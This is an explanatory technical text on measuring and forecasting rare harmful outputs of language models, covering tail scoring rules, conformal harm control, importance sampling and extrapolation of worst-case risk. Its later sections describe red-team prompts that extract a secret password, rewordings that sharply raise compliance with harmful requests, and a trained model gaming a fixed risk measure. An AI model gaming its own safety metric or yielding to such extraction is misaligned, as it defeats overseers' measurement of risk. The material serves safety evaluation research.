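Giving severe outcomes more weight in the score has the same flaw as discarding the others. If a case counts only when its severity is above a threshold, the best strategy is to predict for every prompt that severity is certain to exceed it. A weighted CRPS avoids this by weighting the values z in the integral instead of the cases. With a weight of 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, every case still counts, and a forecast is penalized for putting too much probability in the tail. In the simulation, the perfect forecast again scored best on this measure, at 0.018, against 0.575 for the extremist.

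The same score barely separated the perfect forecast from the one that ignored the inputs, which got 0.019. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were generally no better than unweighted ones at detecting which forecast was superior. Weighted scores can also favour the wrong forecast when data are scarce. If no outcome in the test set exceeds the threshold, the weighted CRPS depends only on the probability that each forecast puts above it, and the forecast with the thinner tail gets the better score. In a simulation with 100 heavy-tailed outcomes, as the threshold rose, statistical tests stopped favouring the better forecast and increasingly favoured a normal distribution.

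### Scores that depend on a few cases

If harm follows a Pareto distribution with α at or below 2, every predictor has an infinite expected squared error. The expected difference between two predictors' squared errors is finite if mean harm is finite, but the average difference over a test set is very unstable.

Suppose one predictor is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 test cases, and another is 9 too high on each of those 999. The last case has severity 35,000. The first predictor gives it 11 and the second gives it 20, so both are far too low. Yet the second predictor's mean squared error is lower by about 550, because being 9 closer on the last case reduces its total squared error by more than its errors on the other 999 cases add.

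A test set without extreme cases can make a predictor that underestimates harm look better than an accurate one. If severities are Pareto with α = 1.1, the true mean is 11. A predictor that always gives 11 beats one that always gives 6 only if the test cases average more than 8.5, and in most samples of 1,000 they don't. Brehmer and Strokorb note in their discussion that even when a score has the right minimum, its average can vary so much that practical sample sizes are too small.

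The quantile loss is steadier, because one outcome can't change the gap between two predictors' losses by more than the gap between their predictions. In the example with the severity of 35,000, that limit is 9. But at extreme levels the quantile loss also tends to favour low predictions. If every prediction q is above the largest outcome, the total loss is (1 − τ) × Σ(q − y), so the lowest prediction has the smallest loss, whatever the true quantile is.

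In *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles*, Gandy, Jana and Veraart (2020) address the shortage of extreme cases by testing each method on a less extreme quantile, with proportionally less data to predict from. Suppose 7,500 outcomes are available and the target is the level that one outcome in 15,000 exceeds, so the expected number of exceedances in the data is 0.5. A method can instead use 441 of the outcomes to predict the level that one in 882 exceeds. The expected number of exceedances among those 441 is again 0.5, but the other 7,059 outcomes should include about eight, enough for the quantile loss to be informative. The researchers repeat this with different subsets and several quantile levels, and choose the method with the lowest combined loss.

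The simulations used this procedure to choose among 20 versions of a generalised Pareto forecast with different thresholds. For data with a tail exponent of 2, the true quantile was about 253. The typical error of the chosen forecast was 473 with the ordinary quantile loss and 125 with the new procedure. Taking the median of the 20 forecasts gave an error of 143, so much of the improvement came from avoiding forecasts that were far off.

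The procedure failed badly when only 1% of outcomes came from the heavy-tailed part of the distribution. The true quantile was about 32, and the typical error rose from 34 to 506 because a subset of 441 outcomes contained only about four from the tail. A variant that fits each method to most of the data and tests it on the rest had an error of 25. This failure matters for safety data, because nearly all outcomes are harmless and the harmful ones may follow a different pattern. Gandy and colleagues also left input-dependent predictions to future work, so their method can compare estimates for a whole dataset but not yet severity predictors.

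### Calibration in the tail

Calibration tests ask whether outcomes agree with the predicted probabilities, without comparing predictors. The usual test checks that a share τ of outcomes falls at or below the predicted τ quantile, for every τ. Allen and colleagues show that a forecast can pass it without being reliable for extremes, and define tail calibration with two conditions for a high threshold t:

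- Occurrence: the average predicted probability of exceeding t matches the share of outcomes that exceed it.
- Severity: outcomes above t are spread as the forecasts predicted for outcomes above t.

For the severity condition, one calculates (F(y) − F(t))/(1 − F(t)) for each outcome y above t. This is the predicted probability that an outcome above t would be no worse than y. If the forecasts are right, these values are evenly spread between 0 and 1. Although the condition uses cases selected by outcome, it avoids the forecaster's dilemma by comparing them with what the forecast implied for such cases. The occurrence condition detects forecasts that exaggerate the chance of disaster.

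Either condition can hold without the other. If a forecast makes every severity above t ten times too likely, the predicted distribution of severities above t is still correct, so only the occurrence condition fails. For the opposite case, suppose severity is exponential with mean 10 for half the prompts and mean 1 for the rest, and a predictor uses these two distributions equally often but assigns them to prompts at random. Its average predicted probability of a severity above 30 is about 2.5%, which is correct. But nearly all the severities above 30 come from the prompts with mean 10, and for half of those prompts the predicted average excess is 1 when the true average is 10. The severity condition therefore fails, because the predictor doesn't distinguish the dangerous prompts from the rest.

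A predictor with separate quantile heads allows a rough version of this test. Among outcomes above its 0.99 quantile, one in ten should also be above its 0.999 quantile. In 10,000 test cases, about 100 outcomes should exceed the first quantile, and about ten of those should exceed both. If 30 exceed both, the predicted tail is too thin.

Developers can also train for tail calibration. In *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025) forecast UK wind speeds with simple statistical models, neural networks that predict a distribution's parameters, and generative networks. None was calibrated for extreme winds, not even the more flexible models. Training with any strictly proper scoring rule leads to the true distribution if the model can represent it and has enough data. Real models can't represent it exactly, so training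 compromises between parts of the distribution and may fit the tail poorly.

Adding a weighted score to the loss, or a penalty for tail miscalibration, improved calibration for extreme winds but made it worse for ordinary ones. A safety team might accept that trade-off, especially if another predictor handles ordinary cases. But when the threshold is very high, most training batches contain no severe outcomes, so the penalty can't measure the spread of severe outcomes in those batches.

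### Conformal control of a language model's worst responses

The methods above test predictions, but a developer may care more about limiting harm. Chen and colleagues limit it with a cutoff on an automatic harm score. A language model writes many responses to each prompt in a calibration set, and both the automatic scorer and human raters score them. For any cutoff, the researchers keep the responses with automatic scores below it and record the worst human rating among them, or 0 if none remain. Raising the cutoff cannot lower this worst rating.

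They then estimate the CVaR of the worst ratings across prompts and add a margin for sampling error. They choose the highest cutoff for which this sum stays below a target, both at that cutoff and at every lower one. In use, the system generates responses until one scores below the cutoff, or declines to answer. With 95% confidence, the CVaR of human-rated harm is then at most the target.

The guarantee holds even if the automatic scorer is inaccurate, although the system then has to reject more responses. This is an advantage over trusting a severity predictor's own quantiles, which may be wrong in ways nobody has measured.

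In the experiment, Llama 2 7B wrote 40 responses to each of 10,000 prompts from a dataset designed to provoke toxic text. The researchers used scores from the toxicity classifier Detoxify in place of human ratings, and used versions of Detoxify retrained on biased data as the automatic scorers. The retrained versions' scores had rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.78 with the original Detoxify's scores. The researchers used 60% of the prompts to set the cutoff and the rest to test it. CVaR stayed at or below the target in all the settings they report, and better automatic scorers reduced the number of responses the system had to generate.

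The most extreme setting covered the worst 10% of prompts, or 600 of the 6,000 calibration prompts. The worst 0.1% would be only six prompts. The guarantee for the main version of the method holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, and it assumes that ratings have a maximum. Suppose the maximum is 10,000, and one prompt in 10,000 leads to a response that severe, which the automatic scorer doesn't recognise. These responses alone add 100 to the CVaR for the worst 1%. But 55% of calibration sets of 6,000 prompts contain none of them, so the method could certify a CVaR of 20 and be wrong more than half the time, instead of 5% of the time.

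Chen and colleagues also tested two versions with finite-sample guarantees. The simpler one allows for an error of √(log(2/0.05)/(2n)) in the observed share of prompts below any rating, where n is the number of calibration prompts. With 6,000 prompts this error is about 0.018, so the bound for every quantile above 0.982 is the maximum rating. Learning anything about the 0.999 quantile this way would take about 1.8 million prompts. The other version gives tighter bounds for extreme quantiles but was still more conservative than the main one.

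### Coverage overall and on harmful inputs

All these conformal guarantees are averages over prompts like those in the calibration set. Like a correct overall exceedance rate, they can hold even if the predictor fails on rare harmful inputs. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind where the outcome always exceeds the predicted 0.999 quantile. If outcomes exceed it on 0.09% of other prompts, the overall rate is still 0.1%. Collecting more random test cases would confirm that rate more precisely and make the predictor look more trustworthy.

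CVaR can hide the same failure. If 0.1% of prompts always lead to the maximum toxicity score of 1, they add only 0.01 to the CVaR for the worst 10% of prompts, which is small compared with the experiment's targets, which ranged from 0.15 to 0.35.

Errors can also cancel between groups of equal size. Allen and colleagues describe a forecaster whose distributions are too high half the time and too low the other half. In their example, outcomes are normally distributed and exceed the forecast's 0.99 quantile about 0.1% of the time when the forecast is too high and 1.9% when it is too low. The average is exactly 1%, and the forecast passes the ordinary calibration test at every level.

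The direct remedy is to test harmful prompts separately, but the sample sizes in the table then count only harmful prompts. Detecting a tripled exceedance rate at the 0.999 quantile takes about 5,300 of them. If one prompt in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 53 million prompts. Developers can reduce this number by searching for harmful prompts or writing them. They can also test a lower quantile, such as 0.9, where roughly 40 harmful prompts are enough to tell an exceedance rate of 10% from one of 30%. That test would expose a predictor that badly underestimates a whole category of harm, but it wouldn't show how well the predictor estimates the worst 0.1% of outcomes within the category.

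Red-team prompts may also differ from those real users send. Chen and colleagues say their guarantee may not hold when the prompts change, and suggest giving more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. This could work if a kind of harmful request already in the calibration set becomes more common, but it can't work for kinds the set doesn't contain.

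## Tails measured in language models, and forecasts of the worst case

A language model that refuses a harmful request may still have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of complying the next time someone sends it. A test that samples one response and records it as "safe" or "harmful" can't measure that chance. Researchers can instead estimate the chance of a harmful response to each prompt, called its risk score, and then forecast the highest score among the prompts the model will receive in deployment. The risk score doesn't measure severity, so two prompts with the same score could lead to very different amounts of harm.

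### Measuring rare harmful responses

Angell and colleagues tested five small open models on 313 requests that ask directly for harmful help, without trying to get round the models' safety training. An automatic judge scored each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that led to a harmful response.

| Model | Single response, always the most likely next word | At least one of 10,000 sampled responses |
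|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Harmful responses can be rare even when the figures in the last column are high, because a request with only a 0.007% chance of a harmful response per sample has an even chance of producing at least one in 10,000 samples. Repeated sampling still reveals differences between models that don't show up in single responses. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column, but over many samples, about 30 more of the 313 requests got a harmful response from Llama than from Qwen.

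Large samples also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of requests that produced only harmless responses would have at least one flagged. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B shows that the judge errs far less often on that model's responses, but its error rate could differ between models.

Sampling 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, and it still gives little information about chances well below one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They draw responses from a riskier version of the model, which complies more often, and then correct for how much less often the original would have given each response. For k sampled responses x_1 to x_k, the estimated chance of harm is

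(1/k) × Σ h(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

Here h(x) is 1 if response x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that response, and q(x) is the probability that the riskier model does.

Suppose the original model complies with a request once in 10,000 responses and the riskier one complies half the time. If every harmful response is 5,000 times as likely from the riskier model, each has a ratio p/q of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 responses from the riskier model will be harmful, so their ratios add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the correct chance of 0.0001. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful response 95% of the time.

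Real ratios vary much more than those in this example. The researchers make the riskier version by altering the original model's internal activations. The change has to be strong enough that harmful responses are no longer rare, but if it is too strong, the two models write very different text. Small differences also accumulate over a long response. If one model gives each of 200 tokens a 5% higher probability than the other does, it is about 17,000 times as likely to produce the whole response. The estimate can then depend on a few responses with large ratios, much as the mean of a heavy-tailed sample depends on a few extreme values.

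Importance sampling matched the estimates from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. About 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless questions, with the largest savings where such answers were rarest. It requires access to the model's weights. The formula is correct on average if the riskier model can produce every harmful response that the original can. But if the riskier model hardly ever produces one of the original's kinds of harmful response, most runs will miss that kind and underestimate the risk.

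Rewording a request can change the estimated chance of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Qwen2.5-7B's estimated chance of complying was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the riskiest rewording. If a severity predictor can't distinguish such rewordings, an upper quantile could indicate a risk that the typical value doesn't.

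Developers could also use these estimates as training labels. With one sampled response per prompt, nearly every prompt with a one-in-10,000 risk gets the same label as a prompt with no risk. The estimated probabilities would distinguish the two, much as Baggio and Muzy's networks learned more about rare events from measured rainfall than from yes-or-no labels. Angell and colleagues didn't train a predictor this way, so whether the advantage carries over to text is unknown.

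The researchers tested whether risks measured on some prompts predict the worst risk among others. If a share F(τ) of prompts have a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)^n. For example, if 99.9% of prompts have a risk of at most 10%, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new prompts exceeds 10% is 63%. The researchers split the 7,725 reworded requests at random, estimated F from 30% of them and accurately predicted the worst risks among the rest.

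This is an easy test because nearly every request had rewordings in both parts. The formula also needs an extra assumption for risks higher than any in the evaluation set. Without one, the observed F is 1 at those levels, so the formula predicts no chance of a worse prompt, however many new prompts arrive.

### Severe outputs from black-box models

A yes-or-no judge can't show how quickly outcomes become rarer as they get more severe. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses only a model's responses to estimate the probability that severity exceeds a chosen level. It measures severity by how many tokens a response contains or how repetitive it is. Long or repetitive responses waste computing resources rather than hurt people, but length has natural units, unlike most safety ratings.

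Their method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose the worst tenth of an initial batch of prompts produce more than 800 tokens. The researchers make small random changes to those prompts and keep only the changes that still lead to more than 800 tokens, which gives a second batch above that level. If the worst tenth of this batch exceed 2,000 tokens, they repeat the process at that level to get a third batch. If 30% of the third batch exceed the target of 4,000 tokens, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%. Each stage needs few prompts because it only estimates the probability of a fairly common event.

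The paper reports severe outputs from all ten open models tested and from two leading commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An estimate required as few as 200 prompts. The commercial models were tested only on length.

The probabilities apply to an artificial set of prompts, which the researchers generate by converting random numbers into tokens from another language model's vocabulary. Changing that model changes the prompts, and the estimated risks varied substantially when the researchers did so. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under controlled conditions, not as rates to expect in deployment. The staged search also finds extreme prompts by going through moderately bad ones, so it could easily miss a catastrophic prompt whose close variants are all harmless.

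Each model always chose the most likely next token, so it had only one possible response to each prompt, and the tail comes entirely from variation across prompts.

### Extending a line to deployment scale

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tackle the problem of risks above the highest one measured. Their forecast has five steps:

1. Take a sample of m prompts and measure, for each, the probability p that the model shows the unwanted behaviour.
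2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and has no upper limit.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate what share of all prompts would score higher than each. The usual estimate for the i-th highest is i/(m + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative because higher scores are rarer.
5. For a deployment with n prompts, set the share to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert this score back to a probability.

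On this scale, a straight line means each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p by the same factor. That factor is 2 in the invented example below, so the exponent halves at each step. The first two rows come from an evaluation and the other two are forecasts.

| Share of prompts with a higher risk | Probability p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10^(−16) | −3.61 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10^(−8) | −2.91 |
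| 1 in 10,000 | 10^(−4) | −2.22 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10^(−2) | −1.53 |

No prompt in an evaluation of 1,000 would probably cause a visible failure here, but the worst of 100,000 prompts would cause one in about 1% of attempts. The line has the same form as the generalised Pareto extrapolation with shape 0, applied to risk scores instead of severities, so the forecast depends on the assumption that the scores have an exponential tail.

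Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most tests, p was the probability that the model being tested would output one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but much lower than the probability of a harmful answer in any wording. The researchers made forecasts for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

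The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Normal distribution fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among the deployment prompts | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, with one response per prompt | 1.3 | 2.5 |

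The last quantity can be high even when no single prompt is dangerous, because small risks add up over many prompts.

The line did better because it uses only the tail, whereas the normal distribution mainly reflects ordinary prompts. An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of about 50. The researchers report that 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Larger evaluations reduced the error, which fell from 2.2 with 100 evaluation prompts to 1.3 with 1,000 for a deployment of 10,000 prompts. The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the normal distribution, so it usually overestimated the risk.

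In a more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted how many contained a keyword from a correct answer. The average forecast error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the highest probability in the evaluation would stay the highest. These probabilities were large enough to estimate from a few hundred samples, which left less room for errors of many orders of magnitude. They suggest using importance sampling to measure smaller probabilities with less computation.

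They also measured how likely the model was to choose power-seeking or similar answers to multiple-choice questions under each of 100,000 system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular application. The line's average error for single questions was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's. When they averaged each system prompt's results over ten questions, the line had no clear advantage over the baseline.

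These tests extrapolated by at most about three orders of magnitude from evaluation to deployment, and always drew both sets of prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues say that going further would require "only slightly more extrapolation" on the graph. The line would indeed be only slightly longer, but the tests can't show whether the tail stays straight over the extra distance, or whether a new kind of prompt appears there.

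### Why the forecast can be too low

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), earlier titled *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, applied the forecast to real prompts. It took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. It tested eleven open models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven.

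To explain such errors, they split the forecast error for the highest deployment score into parts:

forecast − actual = T + C − G + remainder

T is noise from the chance selection of prompts. Its distribution is the same for every model, apart from a scale factor that depends on how fast the scores rise in the tail. With ten scores and the usual estimates of their rarity, T tends to make the forecast too high. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,001 event, but averaged on a logarithmic scale, it is about 1.8 times as rare. The other nine scores are closer to their assumed rarity, so the fitted line is too steep. Even if the true tail is straight, a forecast for 100,000 prompts made from 1,000 will on average equal the expected highest score among about 460,000. This probably helps explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high. Different estimates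 of rarity can remove this bias but not the random variation.

C comes from curvature. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster and faster as prompts get rarer, because the tail is then heavier than the line implies, and too high if the rise slows. The curvature differs between models, unlike the distribution of the noise.

G comes from kinds of input that the deployment contains but the evaluation lacks. It is the amount by which the highest score among those inputs exceeds the highest score among all other deployment prompts, or zero if it doesn't. In the example above, suppose one prompt in 10,000 is of a kind that makes the model fail 90% of the time. About 90% of evaluations with 1,000 prompts would contain none of these, and their forecast for 100,000 prompts would still be around 1%, even though the deployment would contain about ten of them.

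The two sets of results therefore don't conflict. Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts about a given substance with the same instructions, so their prompts were probably more alike than those of real users. With more varied prompts, curvature and missing kinds of prompts can outweigh the upward bias from noise.

The remainder is small for tails close to exponential. For Pareto tails, it is as large as the noise no matter how big the evaluation is, so the three named parts don't fully explain the error when the scores are heavy-tailed.

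### Training a model to fail predictably

If scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method can't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore keep the straight-line forecast and train the model being assessed until the forecast fits it. Their results show how much of the forecasting problem comes from the tail, but not that quantile training works, because they don't train a separate severity predictor.

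At each training step, they randomly split a set of prompts into a small fit set, which plays the part of the evaluation, and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the first and compare it with the highest scores in the second. The loss is

Σ w_j × (forecast_j − actual_j)²

where actual_j is the j-th highest score in the deployment set, and forecast_j is the line's prediction for it. The weights w_j make each tenfold increase in deployment size count equally. The split changes at every step because, with a fixed split, the model learned to raise its scores on the particular prompts in the fit set.

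A larger danger is that a model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly worse. In one run with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared forecast error on new data fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main method therefore blocks any part of the gradient that would raise a risk score. A separate penalty discourages changes to the model's ordinary behaviour.

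In the first main experiment, a password game, the system prompt gives Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, a secret password and tells it never to reveal the password. Each user prompt tries to extract it. The risk score depends on the probability that the model's next token is the password. About 0.3% of the prompts are much more dangerous than the rest because a search algorithm optimised them against the model. A fit set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains some. The researchers trained on 33 passwords and tested on seven others.

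The second experiment uses an agent that must reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. The risk score is the agent's expected regret, the gap between its return and the best possible return. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15% have many. The fit set contains 96 layouts and the deployment set 1,920, so layouts with many traps are again usually missing from the fit set but present in the deployment set.

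The table shows the factor by which each method reduced the squared error of the forecast for the highest score. Calibration corrects the forecast with a straight-line adjustment learned from the training sets. Direct risk reduction trains the model to lower its risk scores, or to raise its return in the grid, without regard to the forecast.

| Method | Password game | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration alone | Below 6 | 6 |
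| Direct risk reduction | Below 6 | 15 |
| Direct risk reduction with calibration | Below 6 | 26 |
| Training for the forecast | About 60 | 14 |
| Training for the forecast with calibration | About 75 | 52 |

These factors are for squared errors, so a factor of 60 makes the error itself about eight times smaller, and a factor of 14 nearly four times smaller. In the grid, training for the forecast had no advantage over direct risk reduction until the researchers added calibration. It did raise the agent's average return more, by 27% compared with 18% for direct risk reduction.

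Both kinds of training cut the highest leak probability in the password game by about 40 orders of magnitude. At that level, an accurate forecast has little practical value, because leak probabilities of 10^(−40) and 10^(−30) are both negligible. Most of the gain in safety came from lowering the risk, and direct risk reduction did that about as well. Training for the forecast changed the model less than direct risk reduction did. Measured on the first token of responses to ordinary prompts, the change was more than a hundred times smaller when the model used its usual reasoning step, but only about half as large without that step, which is how the researchers measured risk.

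A forecast can also improve because training narrows the spread of the scores, which shrinks every part of the error without making the tail straighter. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in a version of the password game with a stricter system prompt. Their main method reduced the squared error 185-fold. But when they rescaled the trained model's scores to roughly the original spread, the squared error was five times larger than before training. They treat the rescaled figure as a diagnostic rather than a definitive measure, but it suggests the largest improvements came mostly from the narrower spread.

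They therefore developed a gentler method, which penalises changes in the spread and lets scores return towards their original values. It reduced the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. After rescaling, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2. The forecast improved for 33 of 40 new sets of WildChat prompts, and the model still answered ordinary questions normally. These smaller factors are better evidence that training can change the shape of a tail than the factor of 60 is.

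### Whether the score still means anything

Any training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure of risk. In the password game, the score covers only the first token of the response, so a model could lower its score by revealing the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in models with 4 billion parameters by sampling 8,064 longer responses from each. The original model leaked the password in 388 responses, 170 of them after the first token. Neither the model trained for the forecast nor the one trained directly to lower risk leaked it in any response.

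This check is more convincing than Dorka's test of extremely poor responses, which used the same reward model for training and scoring. But finding no leaks in 8,064 responses only rules out an average leak rate above about 0.04%, at 95% confidence. That result can't confirm a reduction of tens of orders of magnitude, and the check doesn't cover indirect leaks, such as a hint or a translation, unless the researchers look for them.

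Schwarzer and Niekum also tried five forecasting methods that they hadn't used in training, including a generalised Pareto fit. The errors of these methods fell by large factors too, which suggests that training didn't just make the model fit one particular method. Preserving the model's broader behaviour is harder. In the first training runs on WildChat prompts, the penalty for changing the model was applied to the wrong token, and both kinds of training left the models unable to reply normally.

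### What missing kinds of input mean for a severity predictor

The missing-kind term also applies to severity predictors. Suppose one request in 10,000 is of an unusual kind, and a developer trains a predictor on 1,000 randomly chosen requests. Most samples of that size contain no request of the unusual kind. The training data are then the same whether those requests are harmless or catastrophic, so training produces the same predictor. Whatever loss the developer uses, that predictor can't be right in both cases.

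Several remedies from earlier sections fail here because they rely only on the sampled cases. A 0.999 quantile head learns from the same cases as a head for the mean. A generalised Pareto fit can follow a curved tail, but it has no information about prompts from a different distribution. Calibration on random cases, including conformal calibration, corrects only the errors that appear in those cases. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a straight-line correction to the forecast can't remove the missing-kind error, because the forecast is the same whether or not the deployment will contain the missing kind.

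Unlike the straight-line forecast, a severity predictor uses the content of the prompt. If its training data include attacks on company networks but not on power grids, it may still rate a request to attack a power grid as dangerous. A predictor built on a large language model can also use what that model learned from text without severity labels. The predictor could realistically generalise to rare harmful inputs this way, but that depends on its features and on how closely the new kind of harm resembles the old ones. Training it to predict a quantile instead of a mean matters here only if doing so changes those features.

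Schwarzer and Niekum's method also needs examples. The dangerous prompts and layouts in their tests were new but of the same kinds as those in training. In another test, they took the fit sets only from the mildest family of password prompts and the deployment sets from the others. The original model's squared forecast error rose from 3.1 to 13.8. Training reduced this error by a factor of about 59, but only when it included samples from the harsher families.

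Collecting such examples at random is slow. If a kind of request makes up one input in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Writing or searching for prompts is faster if the developer already suspects a particular danger. For a danger that nobody has thought of, the developer has to rely on its resemblance to something already in the data.
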